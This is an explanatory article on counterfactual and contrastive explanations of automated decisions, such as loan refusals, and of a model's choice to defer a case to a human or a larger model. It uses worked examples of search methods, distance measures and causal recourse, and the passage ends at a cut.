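# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of automated decisions, and of a model's choice to defer

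## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what it means for a model to defer

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states a change to the case that would have led the same system to decide otherwise. In the usual example, a lender's software turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the lender explains that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed that organisations give people such explanations whenever software makes, or helps to make, a decision about them.

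A model defers when it passes a case to a human or another model instead of deciding it. For example, a lender's software can send difficult applications to a loan officer, and a small language model can send hard questions to a larger, more expensive one. An applicant whose file went to the officer can ask why, just as a refused applicant can, but the answer depends on more than the file's contents. It may depend on how good the officer is, what the officer's time costs, and a threshold that someone at the bank chose.

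### The definition and its three aims

Wachter and colleagues give counterfactual explanations a fixed form: the system returned score $p$ because a set of variables $V$ had the values $v_1, v_2, \dots$; if $V$ had instead had the values $v_1', v_2', \dots$ and everything else had stayed constant, the system would have returned $p'$. In the loan case, $V$ contains only income, $p$ is the refusal and $p'$ is the offer, while the applicant's debts, age and years in the job stay the same.

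Many statements of this form are true of any one refusal. If £45,000 would have been enough, £60,000 probably would have been too, and so perhaps would a request for a smaller loan. The ideal statement describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues borrow the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophy for this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a possible world as a way the world could be or could have been. The closest world in which the applicant gets the loan is the one that otherwise most resembles the real world. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure this resemblance. It is unclear, for example, whether a pay rise of £15,000 is a bigger or smaller change than paying off a credit card. In practice, a programmer picks a measure of distance, and a computer searches for the nearest altered case that reverses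 the decision.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several statements that describe different close worlds, rather than only the closest, because the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter or something that rarely happens in real life. One statement might be about income, for example, and another about existing debt.

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a system even if the system decides badly. Their example is someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. It is true that the person would have been trusted less with a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. The explanation also tells an applicant only one outside fact that the decision depended on, not how the software processed that fact, which in a modern model may have involved millions of internal values.

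Wachter and colleagues name three things a person might want from such a statement. The first is to understand the decision: the applicant learns that income was a factor. The second is to contest it. If the lender has the wrong income on file, the applicant has grounds for a challenge and knows what to check in a record that may contain tens of thousands of items. The third is to get a different result in future, for instance by judging whether to apply again after a pay rise. They concluded that European data-protection law offered little support for any of the three.

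These aims can call for different explanations of the same refusal. Someone who wants to contest a decision is helped by an explanation that points to a wrong entry, even one whose true value nobody can change, such as a date of birth. Someone who wants a loan next year needs to know about a change they can make. The third aim also requires assumptions that the other two don't. The lender must be using the same model next year, or have promised to honour the old terms. The definition also holds all other variables constant, but Wachter and colleagues concede that an applicant who raises their income by changing career may alter other variables too.

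They also note that one counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. If the closest change that flips a decision includes the applicant's race, then the system's treatment of that applicant depends on race. But race may still have affected the decision even if that change doesn't include it. For the same reason, they do not offer counterfactuals as a test of whether a system is fair overall, which requires statistics on many cases.

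### Why-questions as contrasts

"You would have got the loan on £45,000" describes something that did not happen, so it is not obviously an answer to "why did you refuse me?". One defence of treating it as one comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that the key feature of an explanation is that it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Another comes from work on the form of why-questions.

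Every event has many causes, but people accept only a few of them as explanations. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but normally only the spark explains it. Which causes people accept also depends on who is asking. When there is a famine in India, a farmer there may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for failing to store enough food. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that the two are answering different questions. The farmer wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the official wants to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries. Each question compares the event with an alternative, which Lipton calls the foil, and the foil determines which causes count as an answer.

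Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, provided Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis but doesn't explain the contrast.

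David Lewis had offered a rival test, in which the explanation must be a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. In Lewis's example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would explain nothing but would still pass the test. The objection seems right, but Lipton lists gaps in his own account too. His account works best when there are two actual cases to compare, and real cases usually differ in several respects at once.

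Lipton remarks that people who compare Smith with Jones would rather compare Smith with a Smith who had stayed healthy, but they can't, so they use Jones as a stand-in. With a computer program, anybody with access to the system can run the better experiment by entering the same application again with one figure changed. Comparing two real applicants who received different decisions is in principle the second-best method, but it is still useful and is sometimes all an outsider can do.

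Miller (2017) brought these ideas to computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask why P happened usually mean why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she opened it rather than leave it closed, open the window or let Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

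A foil also makes the answer shorter. A full explanation of why a program labelled a picture as a beetle would have to cover everything that makes something a beetle. To explain why it chose beetle rather than spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil and are simply requests for the causal history of a fact, which people tend to make out of curiosity. Someone who has just been refused a loan is probably not asking out of curiosity, so the dispute matters little here.

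Miller also distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual proper, which is a different cause. The word "counterfactual" is often used for both. For the refused applicant, the foil is getting the loan and the counterfactual is an income of £45,000. A contrastive explanation is any answer to a question of the form "why this decision rather than that one?", and a counterfactual explanation is one that answers by altering the input.

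### Scores and boundaries

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories, such as applicants who will repay and applicants who will not. Many classifiers first compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that serves as an estimated probability, and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose the lender's program approves anyone who scores 0.5 or above, the applicant on £30,000 scores 0.35, and each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.01. The applicant's score would then reach 0.5 at an income of £45,000.

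Every possible application can be plotted as a point on a graph, with income on one axis and debt on the other. The decision boundary is the line where the score equals the threshold, and it separates approvals from refusals. A counterfactual explanation names a point on the other side of the line from the application, and the closest counterfactual is the nearest such point. The same idea applies to real systems, though they use too many variables to draw.

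Deferral adds a third region. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a simple way to do this with two thresholds instead of one. The model outputs no below the lower threshold, yes above the upper one, and PASS in between, where somebody else decides. The deferral boundary separates the cases the model decides from those it passes on, and in this arrangement it has two edges, one at each threshold.

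If the lender sets the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6, the original explanation no longer holds. An applicant who returns with the £45,000 that the lender named scores 0.5, so the model refers the application to the loan officer rather than approving it.

### Three forms of deferral

The oldest form of deferral is the reject option, a rule by which a model makes no decision when its certainty is too low. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace research on it back to 1970 and explain that it is motivated by the fact that an ordinary model always makes a prediction, even when the prediction is likely to be wrong. In a simple version of the rule, from *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the model assigns a probability to each possible answer and rejects the case if the highest probability is below a threshold $t$.

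Suppose a machine that reads handwritten postcodes gives a digit a 55 per cent chance of being a 7 and a 45 per cent chance of being a 1. If $t$ is 0.9, the envelope goes to a clerk. A higher $t$ means fewer misdirected letters but more envelopes for the clerk to read, and somebody has to choose the balance. Researchers also distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. In ambiguity rejection, the case could plausibly have either of two answers, like the digit that might be a 7 or a 1. In novelty rejection, the model saw little or nothing like the case in training, as when the postcode is in an unfamiliar script.

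The reject option doesn't account for who handles the cases a model passes on, so Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which does. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on a rare kind that lacks pigment. Under a reject option, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, it would be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is particularly strong, the model should hand over even cases on which it is fairly sure.

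To get this behaviour, they train the model to minimise the errors of the whole arrangement. Write $s_i = 1$ if the model passes case $i$ and $s_i = 0$ if it keeps it. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i \left[(1 - s_i)\,\ell_{\text{model},i} + s_i\,\ell_{\text{expert},i}\right],$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong each party is on that case and "expert" means whoever receives it. Training with a reject option uses nearly the same sum, with a fixed penalty in place of the expert's error. Madras and colleagues prove that the two coincide when the expert is equally reliable on every case. So the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, and one that hardly ever holds for human experts, who have their strong and weak subjects like anybody else. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) locates the difference in the same place, in what happens after the model abstains: research on learning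 to defer usually models the performance of the human who takes over.

The expert can be another model. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) describes learning to defer as handing a prediction to "a human expert or a better ML model", and in the third form of deferral, one model defers to another. For example, a company that runs a chat service may own a small, cheap language model and a large, expensive one. A question about the capital of Australia can go to the small model, while a request to find the mistake in a proof should probably go to the large one.

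*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes routers from cascades. A router picks a model based on the query, before any model has answered. A cascade calls models in turn until one gives an answer that looks reliable. In AutoMix, a cascade the survey covers, the small model answers and then checks its own answer, and the system uses the result to decide whether to call the larger model.

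*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives a very simple routing rule. A small add-on estimates the probability that the weaker model will answer correctly, and if the estimate is below a threshold $\tau$, the query goes to the stronger model. Raising $\tau$ sends more queries to the stronger model and costs more. The rule is essentially a reject option in which a second model answers the rejected queries, since the estimate concerns only the weaker model. A query that neither model can answer would therefore still go to the more expensive one.

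### Two questions about one deferred case

Suppose the loan officer refused the applicant who came back with £45,000 and was referred after scoring 0.5. If the applicant asks, "What if the model had decided?", the question can mean two different things.

The question may be what change to the application would have kept it with the model. The answer is an input counterfactual, as before, but about the deferral boundary instead of the boundary between yes and no. In the example there are two answers. If the applicant had earned a little over £55,000, the score would have been above 0.6 and the model would have approved the loan itself. If they had earned a little under £35,000, the score would have been below 0.4 and the model would have refused it itself. Both changes are the same size, so closeness gives no reason to prefer one, and the choice depends on the foil. An applicant who wonders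 why the file went to an officer rather than straight to approval wants the first answer, and the second, though true, is of no use to them.

Both answers also assume that the thresholds stay fixed. Every counterfactual relies on background facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it may be true that a match would have lit if struck, but false that it would have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. For a counterfactual about a refusal, the main background fact is the model itself, while one about a deferral relies on more background facts, which change more easily.

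*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers commonly set the threshold. Each case gets a score for how much better the human is likely to do than the model. The designer decides what share of cases the model should keep and sets the threshold to match. A hospital with enough doctors to read a fifth of its scans would send them the fifth with the highest scores. If it then hires more doctors, it can lower the threshold, and a scan that would have stayed with the model goes to a human instead, even though the scan itself is the same.

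The applicant may instead want to know what the model would have decided on the same application, at £45,000, if it had never gone to the officer. The answer is an outcome counterfactual, which keeps the case the same and changes who decides it. Under the lender's old single threshold of 0.5, the model would have approved the loan, so the applicant missed out on it because the case was handed over. No input counterfactual would have revealed this, but the outcome counterfactual does not explain why the file went to the officer.

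People already reason about outcome counterfactuals when something goes wrong. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a hypothetical clinician who misses a cancer while using an AI system. A later review finds that she would have caught it alone. The paper assigns an illustrative value of −30 to a cancer missed because of the AI, 5 to a cancer found because of it, and 0 to a case in which the AI made no difference. Giving the missed cancer more weight seems realistic. Rather than asking about a different scan, the reviewers hold the patient and the scan fixed and ask what would have happened if the clinician had decided without the AI.

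Palomba and colleagues define the outcome counterfactual precisely, using the framework that statisticians apply to medical trials. Each case has two potential outcomes. $T(0)$ is 1 if the model would get the case right and 0 otherwise, and $T(1)$ is the same for the human. The effect of deferring the case is $\tau = T(1) - T(0)$. It equals 1 when the human would be right and the model wrong, −1 when the human would be wrong and the model right, and 0 when deferring would not change whether the answer is correct. As in a medical trial, where a patient either takes the drug or does not, only one of the two outcomes normally happens, which makes the effect difficult to measure.

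Software sometimes removes the difficulty. A platform that sends some posts to human moderators can also run its model on those posts, with little extra computation, and compare the two answers for each post. The platform can then calculate $\tau$ exactly for every deferred case if the right answer is known. A lender often won't know the right answer, because it can't observe whether an applicant who never got a loan would have repaid it.

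It is harder to find out what doctors would have said about patients the model diagnosed, because the doctors never saw them. Palomba and colleagues describe a hospital in this position, and an outside auditor faces a similar problem if a system's owner will not share the model's answers on deferred cases. Both can still compare patients on either side of the threshold. Those who score just below it stay with the model and those who score just above it go to a doctor, but the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so any jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates the effect of the handover. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that neither the model's average accuracy nor the doctors' would otherwise change abruptly there. It estimates an average effect for patients near the threshold, so a hospital could use it to judge whether the threshold is well placed, but not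 to tell a particular patient what the doctor would have found.

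## How a counterfactual explanation is computed

Training software searches for a neural network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, by changing them little by little until the network's outputs match the known answers for a large set of past cases. Wachter and colleagues compute a counterfactual explanation in nearly the same way, except that their software holds the weights fixed and changes the case.

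### The search

Write $f(x)$ for the score that the model gives to a case $x$, and $y'$ for the score that the person would have needed. The software looks for the altered case $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term measures how far the altered case's score is from the target. The second measures the distance between the altered case and the real one. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

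Suppose a lender scores applications with the rule

$$\text{score} = 0.04 \times \text{income in £1,000s} - 0.5 \times \text{missed payments}$$

and approves anyone who scores 1.0 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment scores 0.7, so the lender refuses. Let the software alter only the income for now, and count every £15,000 as one unit of distance. If $\lambda$ is 1, the sum is smallest when nothing changes, because the shortfall of 0.3 costs only 0.09 when squared, while enough extra income for approval costs 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 10, the minimum moves to an income of about £35,400 and a score of 0.92. If $\lambda$ is 100, it moves to about £37,300 and 0.99. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the result is close enough to the target. In this example the score approaches 1.0 from below without ever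 reaching it, so a lender that used the method would have to aim slightly above its threshold.

To find each minimum, the software works out which small change to the inputs would reduce the sum fastest, makes that change and repeats. It can get stuck at a point where every small step increases the sum, even though a better solution exists further away. Wachter and colleagues deal with this by restarting from several random points and keeping the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

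### Choosing a distance

Now let the software alter missed payments too. The applicant would have got the loan with £7,500 more income, which gives a score of exactly 1.0, or with no missed payment, which gives 1.2. Which change is smaller depends on how many pounds count as much as one missed payment:

| Income that counts as one unit | Distance of £7,500 more income | Distance of one fewer missed payment | Nearer change |
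|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 0.5 | 1 | income |
| £5,000 | 1.5 | 1 | missed payment |

The applicant and the scoring rule are the same in both rows. The answer switches when the unit of income passes £7,500.

The published version of Wachter and colleagues' paper takes these units from the data. For each variable, the software finds the median, measures how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those gaps, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £10,000. It would still be £10,000 if the richest applicant earned a million. The distance is then

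$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

which makes it cheap to move a variable that already differs a lot from person to person. Adding up plain differences, instead of squaring them first, also tends to leave most variables untouched, so the explanation is shorter. Wachter and colleagues offer this as a sensible first choice that others should refine for the task at hand. It does need some refining. If more than half of a lender's applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, the formula divides by zero, and somebody has to choose a number by hand.

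Their first experiment shows how a poorly chosen distance measure can produce meaningless values. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be 0, the average. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with squared differences and no rescaling, the software treated race as a continuous number and proposed values for it such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0.

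They then ran the search twice for each student, with race set to 0 and then to 1, and kept the closer result. The results no longer contained impossible values for race, but some contained impossible grades. One student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and another would have needed −1.6. Exam scores in these data vary by tens of points and grade averages by only one or two, so without rescaling, a huge change in grades counts as a small one.

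Rescaling each variable by its standard deviation lowered the student's counterfactual grade average from 8.4 to 2.9 and raised the counterfactual exam score from 18.3 to 34.1. With the MAD distance, no student's grade average changed, and the only change this student needed was an exam score of 34.9. According to their explanations, the two black students would have needed a higher exam score and to be white. The explanations for the three white students did not include race, although they came from the same network.

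The second experiment used a similar network that estimates the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues looked for values that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, and they kept every variable within its range in the training data. The explanations they print change only one or two variables. One woman would have scored 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3, and another with a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Wachter and colleagues compare these statements to the risk factors that doctors already quote. But a patient can change her insulin level only indirectly, such as through diet or a drug, and either could also shift several of the other variables.

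### Validity, minimality and plausibility

Validity is whether the decision changes when the system runs again on the altered case. Minimality is how close the proposed change is to the smallest one that would change the decision. Plausibility is whether the altered case could occur in reality. The counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4 was valid, since the network predicted an average result for it, but implausible, since no student could have that grade average.

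Validity alone leaves many counterfactuals to choose from. The lender in the example would approve anyone with one missed payment and an income of at least £37,500, or with no missed payments and an income of at least £25,000. Without the missed payment, the applicant would have been approved even with an income £5,000 lower.

A search can also fail to find a valid counterfactual. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports results for DiCE, a popular program, with its default settings. Every counterfactual it produced on two sets of credit data was valid, but on hospital triage data the share ranged from 68 to 99 per cent. Anyone with access to the model can catch these failures by running it on each counterfactual. Plausibility is much harder to check, because it depends on facts about the world that the model may not contain.

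The requirement that the altered case be possible also separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Wachter and colleagues noted that the mathematics is essentially the same. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change to a picture that gives it a different label. Such attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, and the result seems to lie just outside the set of real pictures. If an attacker makes a model read a 9 as a 4 in this way, a person still sees a 9 and learns nothing about what makes a digit a 4. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether the altered case is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They thought counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them to explain decisions about images.

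Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial changes by whether a person can interpret them. They ask that the altered case be realistic and unambiguous, which rules out an image halfway between a 4 and a 9. Many adversarial changes are visible, so Schut and colleagues reject the common idea that these are the changes people can't see.

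### Fewer changes, more options

Some extensions of the basic search aim for sparsity, which means changing as few variables as possible. The MAD distance encourages this indirectly. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a more direct method, in which the distance also includes the share of variables that change. An applicant would probably rather hear about a change in income alone than about small changes to nine entries, even if the nine changes added up to a slightly smaller distance.

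Another aim is to offer several different routes. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K).$$

The first two terms are those of Wachter and colleagues, averaged over the set. The third rewards variety using the determinant of $K$, a table in which the entry for counterfactuals $i$ and $j$ is $1/(1 + d(c_i, c_j))$. The determinant is 0 if any two counterfactuals in the set are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart.

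For the refused applicant, with £15,000 of income as one unit, the options "£37,500 and one missed payment" and "£30,000 and none" are 1.5 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.84. If the second option were instead "£39,000 and one missed payment", the two would be only 0.1 apart and the determinant would fall to 0.17. The applicant would learn almost nothing new from that second option. Options that are far from each other can't all be close to the applicant, so somebody has to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to balance variety against closeness.

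Mothilal and colleagues also changed how the search treats the target. Wachter and colleagues' squared term penalises any distance from $y'$. If the target is a probability of 1 and approval needs only 0.5, the search continues well past the point where the decision flips and recommends larger changes than the applicant needs. DiCE's penalty drops to zero once the score passes the threshold by a small margin. The margin is useful because a case that barely crosses the threshold is likely to fall back below it when the lender retrains the model.

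DiCE counts any change in a categorical variable, such as level of education, as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance on how common each category is, but rejected this because a degree takes years to earn however many people already have one. Counting every change as 1 also ignores how hard the change is to make. Mothilal and colleagues suggest letting users set their own weights and limits, such as a maximum income of 200,000.

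Recent papers still use DiCE's treatment of variety. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the same determinant alongside penalties for distance, number of changes and implausibility. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses DiCE's definition of a diverse set.

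The software can still recommend something that the person can't do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, credit Ustun, Spangher and Liu with the first attempt to turn counterfactuals into advice. Ustun and colleagues search for the change $\delta$ that flips the decision and minimizes a cost function defined by the user. Constraints rule out impossible changes, such as a lower age or a different race. They use integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when the rules are linear and some quantities must be whole numbers. For a linear scoring rule like the lender's, this method finds the exact minimum among the permitted changes without random restarts, and it keeps quantities such as the number of missed payments whole.

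Such a constraint would change the answer for the refused applicant. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the only permitted advice is to earn £7,500 more, whatever the units. The constraint would also hide a missed payment that the bank had recorded by mistake. A lender should therefore probably run the search both with and without the constraints.

### Staying near real cases

An altered case may avoid every change listed as impossible and still not make sense as a whole. Schut and colleagues give the example of a house with one bedroom and six bathrooms. Each number is possible, but the combination is odd. One remedy is to choose the counterfactual from among real past cases, as the program FACE does. Another is to train a second network on real cases and penalise any altered case that this network reproduces badly. Schut and colleagues object that this requires building and maintaining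 the second network, and that such networks don't suit every kind of data.

Another approach uses the classifier's own uncertainty. Low epistemic uncertainty suggests that the altered case resembles real ones, and low aleatoric uncertainty suggests that it isn't borderline. High epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty correspond, respectively, to novelty and ambiguity, the two reasons for rejecting a case under a reject option. A search can also target the boundary of a reject rule instead of the boundary between yes and no.

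To tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, programmers can train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. If two models both give a case a 50 per cent chance of being a yes, they agree, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but much of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement and is epistemic. Sokol and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both examples. In the second, each model's prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

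Schut and colleagues' program changes one variable at a time, choosing the one that most raises the models' average confidence in the target category, and stops when that confidence is high enough. They adapted it from JSMA, an adversarial attack method, and compared the two on handwritten digits, breast-cancer measurements and Boston house prices. They scored realism by how accurately a network trained on the target category could reproduce the altered case, where lower scores are better. Their program scored 0.98, 0.89 and 0.85, against 1.11, 1.06 and 1.50 for JSMA, but its changes were more than twice as large on all three datasets. At least by these measures, there is a trade-off between plausibility and minimality. The realism score is automatic, and Schut and colleagues did not ask people to rate the results.

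Sokol and colleagues later tested how well uncertainty works on its own. They built one program that uses only uncertainty and another that also uses distance, and compared both with four existing methods, including DiCE and FACE, on nine datasets. The uncertainty-only program did well on validity and on avoiding borderline cases, but poorly on closeness to the original case and on the number of variables changed. Adding distance made the counterfactuals closer and more plausible, but it lowered validity somewhat and did not reduce the number of variables changed. The tests left out categorical variables, so they provide little evidence about loan files, which usually contain many.

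A model's uncertainty can also mislead the search. Sokol and colleagues warn that a linear model becomes more certain the further a case lies from the decision boundary, even where it had no training data. The lender's formula would give its highest scores to incomes that none of its customers have ever earned, so a search for certainty alone would move towards cases unlike any real applicant.

### When one change causes another

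Changing one variable often changes others, which none of these searches takes into account. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. An applicant who is told they need a higher income may find a better-paid job, but this resets their time in the job to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. If they stay and wait for a pay rise instead, they gain on both counts and may need a smaller rise than the explanation said. An explanation that mentions only income omits both the risk of changing jobs and the advantage of staying.

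Karimi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank. The lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance is at least \$225,000, and this applicant's total is \$200,000. In an ordinary counterfactual, the applicant would be approved if they earned \$100,000 or had \$30,000 in the bank. But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary. The applicant's expected balance is then \$22,500, so they have \$2,500 more than expected. If they earned \$85,000 and kept the extra \$2,500, their balance would be \$28,000 and their total \$225,000, so a raise of \$10,000 is enough. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, this takes about half as much effort as adding \$5,000 to the balance directly.

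This calculation has three standard steps: working out what is peculiar to the person, changing the variable they can act on, and recomputing everything that depends on it. Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions in this way rather than over altered cases. They prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if the variables the person changes don't affect any others. Otherwise the advice can be too demanding or fail. For example, if a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill to raise the predicted yield, the paddy also becomes colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, and the prediction may not improve.

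Karimi and colleagues tested the idea on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a bad risk, the ordinary method's advice amounted to waiting six years. Their method advised him to wait one year and borrow \$800 less, which would also shorten the loan. For 50 people with bad ratings, the ordinary advice required 39 per cent more effort on average with one kind of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures assume that the causal model is right. The researchers drew the diagram of causes themselves and fitted its equations to the data, and they had already proved that, if the causal model is right, their method can never require more effort than the ordinary one. The experiment therefore shows how much effort their method could save, but doesn't establish that people would actually save it.

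Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) handles this case by using probabilities instead of exact equations.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, treating the variables as independent is right when people are checking their records for mistakes, because if a clerk mistypes an applicant's salary, the bank balance on file doesn't change. Second, it would be extremely hard to build an accurate model of how age, pregnancies and body mass index affect one another, let alone explain it to a lay person, and such a model may be irrelevant. They accept that causal models could help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

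The first reply is convincing for anyone who wants to contest a decision, but it doesn't help someone who wants a different result next year. The second reply shows that good advice is hard to compute, which is a reason for lenders to be careful about offering counterfactuals as advice.

### Who chooses the scale

Even a perfect causal model would not settle which change is the smallest. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders that each scale income and time in the job by how much they vary among the lender's own past applicants. As a result, \$5,000 of income counts as much as a year in the job at one lender, while it takes \$10,000 at the other. The two could give the same person different explanations, and neither figure reflects how hard it would be for that person to earn more or stay in the job. Few applicants will hear that the lender chose to treat the spread of its customers'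 incomes as a measure of effort.

Barocas and colleagues suggest that the money, time or effort a change takes would be a better measure. But this differs from person to person and depends on things the lender can't see. Staying longer in a job may be the smallest numerical change, but poor advice for someone who is about to leave for an employer with better health insurance. The measure is also wrong for some purposes. If a decision depended mainly on something like race, searching for the easiest change can leave applicants believing that the outcome was within their control.

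Whoever sets the scale can set it in their own interest. Lenders decide interest rates as well as approval, so a lender has to choose which loan the counterfactual is about. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could choose the most profitable rate. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out that a different change would have led to a cheaper one.

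Researchers have not settled on a better measure since. Sokol and colleagues still describe realistic distance functions as an open problem. They add that many studies evaluate a method with the same flawed distance it used to find its counterfactuals, which can make the results look better than they are.

One option is to let applicants say how hard each change would be for them. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people could list everything relevant, and they worry about lenders gathering details of family and health to give better advice. Another option is to offer a varied set of counterfactuals, as DiCE does, and let the applicant choose. That leaves the judgement with the right person, but every extra counterfactual reveals more of the model, which many firms want to keep secret. In the example, applicants could work out the lender's decision for everybody if they knew only that the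 rule is linear and that the lowest acceptable income is £37,500 with one missed payment and £25,000 with none.

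## Pairs of near-identical cases that received different decisions

A contrastive pair consists of two cases that are as alike as possible but received different decisions from the same system. The pair can be a refused loan application and its computed counterfactual, or two nearly identical applications from real people, one approved and one refused. For deferral, the pair might be an application that the model decided itself and a very similar one that it sent to the loan officer.

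### Found pairs and edited pairs

The simplest way to get a pair is to search the records. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the nearest unlike neighbour of a case as the closest case in the training data that the model decides differently. Like FACE, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) offers a real case as the explanation, which keeps the explanation realistic. But records often contain no close match. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) counts a pair as good only if the two cases differ in at most two features, and finds that such pairs are rare. It therefore uses the existing good pairs as templates to build counterfactuals for other cases.

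Even a close pair may not show which difference mattered. In the previous section, the lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment. Suppose the nearest successful applicant earns £38,000 and has never missed a payment. Either difference alone might explain the decisions, or both might be needed. Anyone who can run the system can find out by editing the refused file one entry at a time. Under the lender's rule, £38,000 with one missed payment scores 1.02 and £30,000 with none scores 1.2, so either change would have been enough. *NICE* (2021) automates this by copying values from the nearest unlike neighbour into the original case until the decision flips. It always succeeds, because copying every value makes the case identical to the neighbour.

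Records also omit details, such as a change of threshold between two similar scans. So a found pair is good evidence of how the system treated two real people, but it only suggests why their decisions differed. An edited pair can establish that a particular change altered the decision, as long as nothing else changed, but its weakness is that one of the two cases is invented.

### Who edits the text

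An editor can change a single column in a table, but text has no columns, so somebody has to rewrite it. Linguists have long used pairs of words that differ in one sound, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that the difference matters in a language. Three projects from 2019 and 2020 adapted this idea to machine learning, each for a different purpose.

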